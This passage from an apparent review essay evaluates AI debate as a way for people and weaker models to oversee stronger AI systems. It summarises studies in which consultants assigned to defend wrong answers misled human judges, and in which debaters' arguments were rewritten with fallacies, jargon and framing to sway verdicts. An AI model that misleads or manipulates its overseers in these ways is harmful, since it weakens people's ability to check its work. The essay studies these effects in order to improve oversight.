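| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The three pairs that improved did so mainly because the judges rejected more wrong solutions. The critic gave them something to check, such as an input on which the program would fail. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided most of the benefit.

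Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The condition that Elasky and colleagues propose also limits what debate can add. If the critic judges more accurately than the judge, a designer who trusts the critic could use its verdict directly. Passing the critique to a weaker judge makes sense when nobody is willing to trust the critic, but then the judge must be able to verify the critique. A judge can verify that a program crashes on a given input more easily than it can verify a possible confounder that nobody measured.

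### People with strong views about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people who, unlike the judges of the science-fiction stories, already had opinions about the subject. Half held mainstream views of COVID-19. The other half were skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The participants judged 121 claims from Check-COVID, the dataset behind the PROClaim results. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks, which someone with a generally correct view of masks could still get wrong.

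Each judge first called the claim true or false and gave a confidence level. Over three rounds, the judges read arguments from either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, asked questions, and judged the claim again. The debaters and consultants could cite real articles as well as misinformation that the researchers had collected for the false side. The judges saw only the source material that the models cited. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

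| Accuracy before → after | Mainstream judges | Skeptical judges | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 64.2% → 71.1% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Consultancy | 63.4% → 55.9% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Consultancy, consultant right | 63.0% → 86.1% | 60.9% → 81.8% | 61.9% → 83.9% |
| Consultancy, consultant wrong | 63.9% → 28.6% | 57.7% → 46.8% | 60.9% → 37.4% |

The last two rows combine figures that Rahman and colleagues report separately for consultants who agreed and disagreed with the judge's first answer.

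The 15.2-point improvement that the abstract gives for mainstream judges is the difference between their final accuracy after debate (71.1%) and after consultancy (55.9%). Debate itself raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, about the same as the skeptics' 7.0. Half of the 15.2 points comes from the harm consultants did, since mainstream judges ended up right only 28.6% of the time when the consultant was wrong. They seem to have trusted the AI more than the skeptics did, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

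For skeptical judges, the gap between debate and consultancy was 4.7 points. The main text reports this gap as not statistically significant (p = 0.2), but the caption of the main figure gives p < 0.01. A simple test on the session counts gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the main text is more likely to be right. The study doesn't show that debate is better than consultancy for skeptics, although they became more accurate after reading debates.

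The published percentages imply that debate corrected 74 wrong verdicts and turned 43 right ones wrong, a net gain of 31 correct verdicts in 448 sessions. Among mainstream judges, consultancy turned a right verdict wrong in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate.

Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A verdict given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, and a judge who always reported 50% would score 0.25. Debate lowered the average from 0.272 to 0.231, which is slightly better than always reporting 50%, while consultancy raised it from 0.266 to 0.335. Even after debate, judges who were more than 80% sure were overconfident.

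### What the COVID-19 study leaves out

The consultant in this experiment was wrong half the time, which a real adviser seldom would be. Judges were right 83.9% of the time when the consultant was right, compared with 70.1% with debate. If judges reacted to every consultant as they did here, one who was right about 70% of the time would match debate's accuracy, and a better one would exceed it. In the PROClaim tests, both single models that read retrieved evidence got at least 80% of similar claims right. A single model's report of its findings would probably have helped these judges more than a debate between two models assigned to disagree.

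The judges may also have gained from learning about the evidence, even without a debate. To test this, researchers would need a third group that received the same articles but no debaters. A fourth group that only reconsidered its answer would show how much a second attempt helps. Hao and colleagues found that it helped models a great deal.

All 68 people did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well, so the debate judges were more practised and probably more careful. Their first answers were only slightly better than those in the consultancy sessions (63.2% against 61.4%), which suggests that they didn't know much more about COVID-19, but careful readers would probably get more out of a debate. The comparison with consultancy may therefore be too favourable to debate,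 and the design makes it impossible to say by how much.

### Model judges with personas

Rahman and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the judge. In one version, the prompt included a human participant's age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
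| GPT-4o with a persona, known to the debaters | 78.5% |

It is odd that a model would judge medical claims better when pretending to be a member of the public, in half the cases one with mistaken beliefs. With personas, GPT-4o agreed more often with the human judge it was imitating after consultancies (64.7%, up from 52.2% without a persona), but not after debates (66.1%, compared with 67.9%). Its prompts also differed in other ways between the conditions, and GPT-4o may have known many of the answers from its training, so the 78.5% is weak evidence that personas improve oversight.

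To see whether the results extended beyond COVID-19, the researchers tested 184 climate claims using only model judges. Accuracy rose when the consultant was right and fell sharply when the consultant was wrong, while debate gave steadier results. GPT-4o's verdicts depended partly on whether the debater with the right answer spoke first. About four fifths of these claims were true, so a judge that called everything true would have scored about 80%. The results support the finding that a wrong consultant is harmful, but they don't show that people would judge climate claims better after a debate.

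### Checking an AI that is usually right

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to believe a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. But the chatbot is usually trying to give the right answer, and the person knows this. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how well people find the errors that chatbots still make.

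In one experiment, 106 freelancers were each hired to answer 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

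The group with research questions was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so after 48 questions and roughly 16 hours of research each, the participants had done no better than if they had accepted all of its answers.

Online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many took finding no contradiction as support for the answer. One wrote that they "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The research questions GPT-4 suggested were also part of the problem. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

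An earlier pilot with 192 people and GPT-3.5 came closer to testing debate. Participants who could chat with the model were right 69% of the time. Those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, and the model alone scored 75%. The arguments may have helped a little, but the four-point difference could be due to chance, and neither group beat the model.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a chatbot had outscored both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual exam questions, participants were most accurate when they didn't talk to the model before answering. People could be answering when they know the answer and deferring to the model otherwise, a simple strategy that would let the pair beat either one alone without anybody detecting an error in the model's reasoning. The strategy stops helping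 once the model can answer every question the person can.

They knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a frontier model acting as an open consultant. They had not tested debates of several rounds, so their results don't show whether judges could do better with a full debate.

### A newer test with 507 people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, for the two debaters and the consultant. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read one debate or had one consultation, and chose again. Limiting each participant to one debate or consultation avoids the COVID-19 study's problem of practised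 judges.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The 16-point gain is more than twice the gain in the COVID-19 study, but much of it comes from the low starting point. Guessing gives 50% on average, so a group that began at 41.3% and then guessed would be expected to gain almost nine points. The percentages imply 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups this small, neither the final 57.6% nor its lead over consultancy can be clearly distinguished from chance.

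Two further groups, of 127 and 105 people, read debates and then discussed them. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59% after people read the debates. This is better evidence that reading them helped, because the combined group started close to 50%. But debate is still far from reliable, since about four in ten people chose the false statement even after reading. The discussions afterwards added almost nothing. Combining people's separate verdicts into a vote weighted by their confidence gave 65.3%, the highest score in the study, which fits the earlier results on voting and discussion among models.

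Debate had mixed effects on model judges. Before reading anything, these models knew far more about the subjects than the human participants did.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically reliable. GPT-5.2 improved, while Gemma, a very small model, fell to about the level of guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks and least when the judge has to revise a belief. If so, a small model is a risky choice of evaluator for a debate between large ones, even when it does reasonably well by itself.

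The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them. The consultant again had to defend an assigned answer, so the experiment doesn't fill the gap that Recchia and colleagues identified. Its judges were lay people, as in the COVID-19 study. It is still unclear how much debate would help a specialist, who can check more of the argument but may hold firmer views.

### When only one side uses rhetoric

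When Khan and colleagues had copies of one model debate each other, more persuasive models led to more accurate verdicts, but the two sides were equally skilled and both could quote the source. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave one side an advantage. They had models debate which of two suspects had committed the crime in a detective story, then rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing that later arguments kept returning to. The other side's text stayed the same, and neither side could invent facts. The 369 participants each judged one debate without having read the story.

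The rewriting moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six points, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Each of the four techniques moved verdicts by 7 to 11 points, but none of these individual effects was statistically reliable. The researchers had discarded rewritten debates that failed to sway any of six model judges, so an average attempt at manipulation would probably have a smaller effect. The opponent also never got to answer the rewritten arguments, and a challenger who could point out a fallacy might reduce the effect. Only 30% of participants who read a manipulated debate could identify the side using the technique, and those who could were less likely to choose that side.

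Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards the first speaker. But they used only four stories and kept the order of speakers fixed within each one, so the culprit may just have been easier to identify in the two stories where the accusing side spoke first. Running each story in both orders would settle this. If the bias is real, having the sides swap roles, as PROClaim does, would partly correct it.

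Of the 242 participants who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while the rest, who wrote about matters such as motive and opportunity, were right 46% of the time. This difference may again depend on the stories, since some crimes leave better physical evidence than others. An inexpensive follow-up experiment could require half the judges to name the deciding piece of evidence before giving a verdict. In the coffee debate, a judge would then have to look for the table on smoking, and would notice if it was missing.
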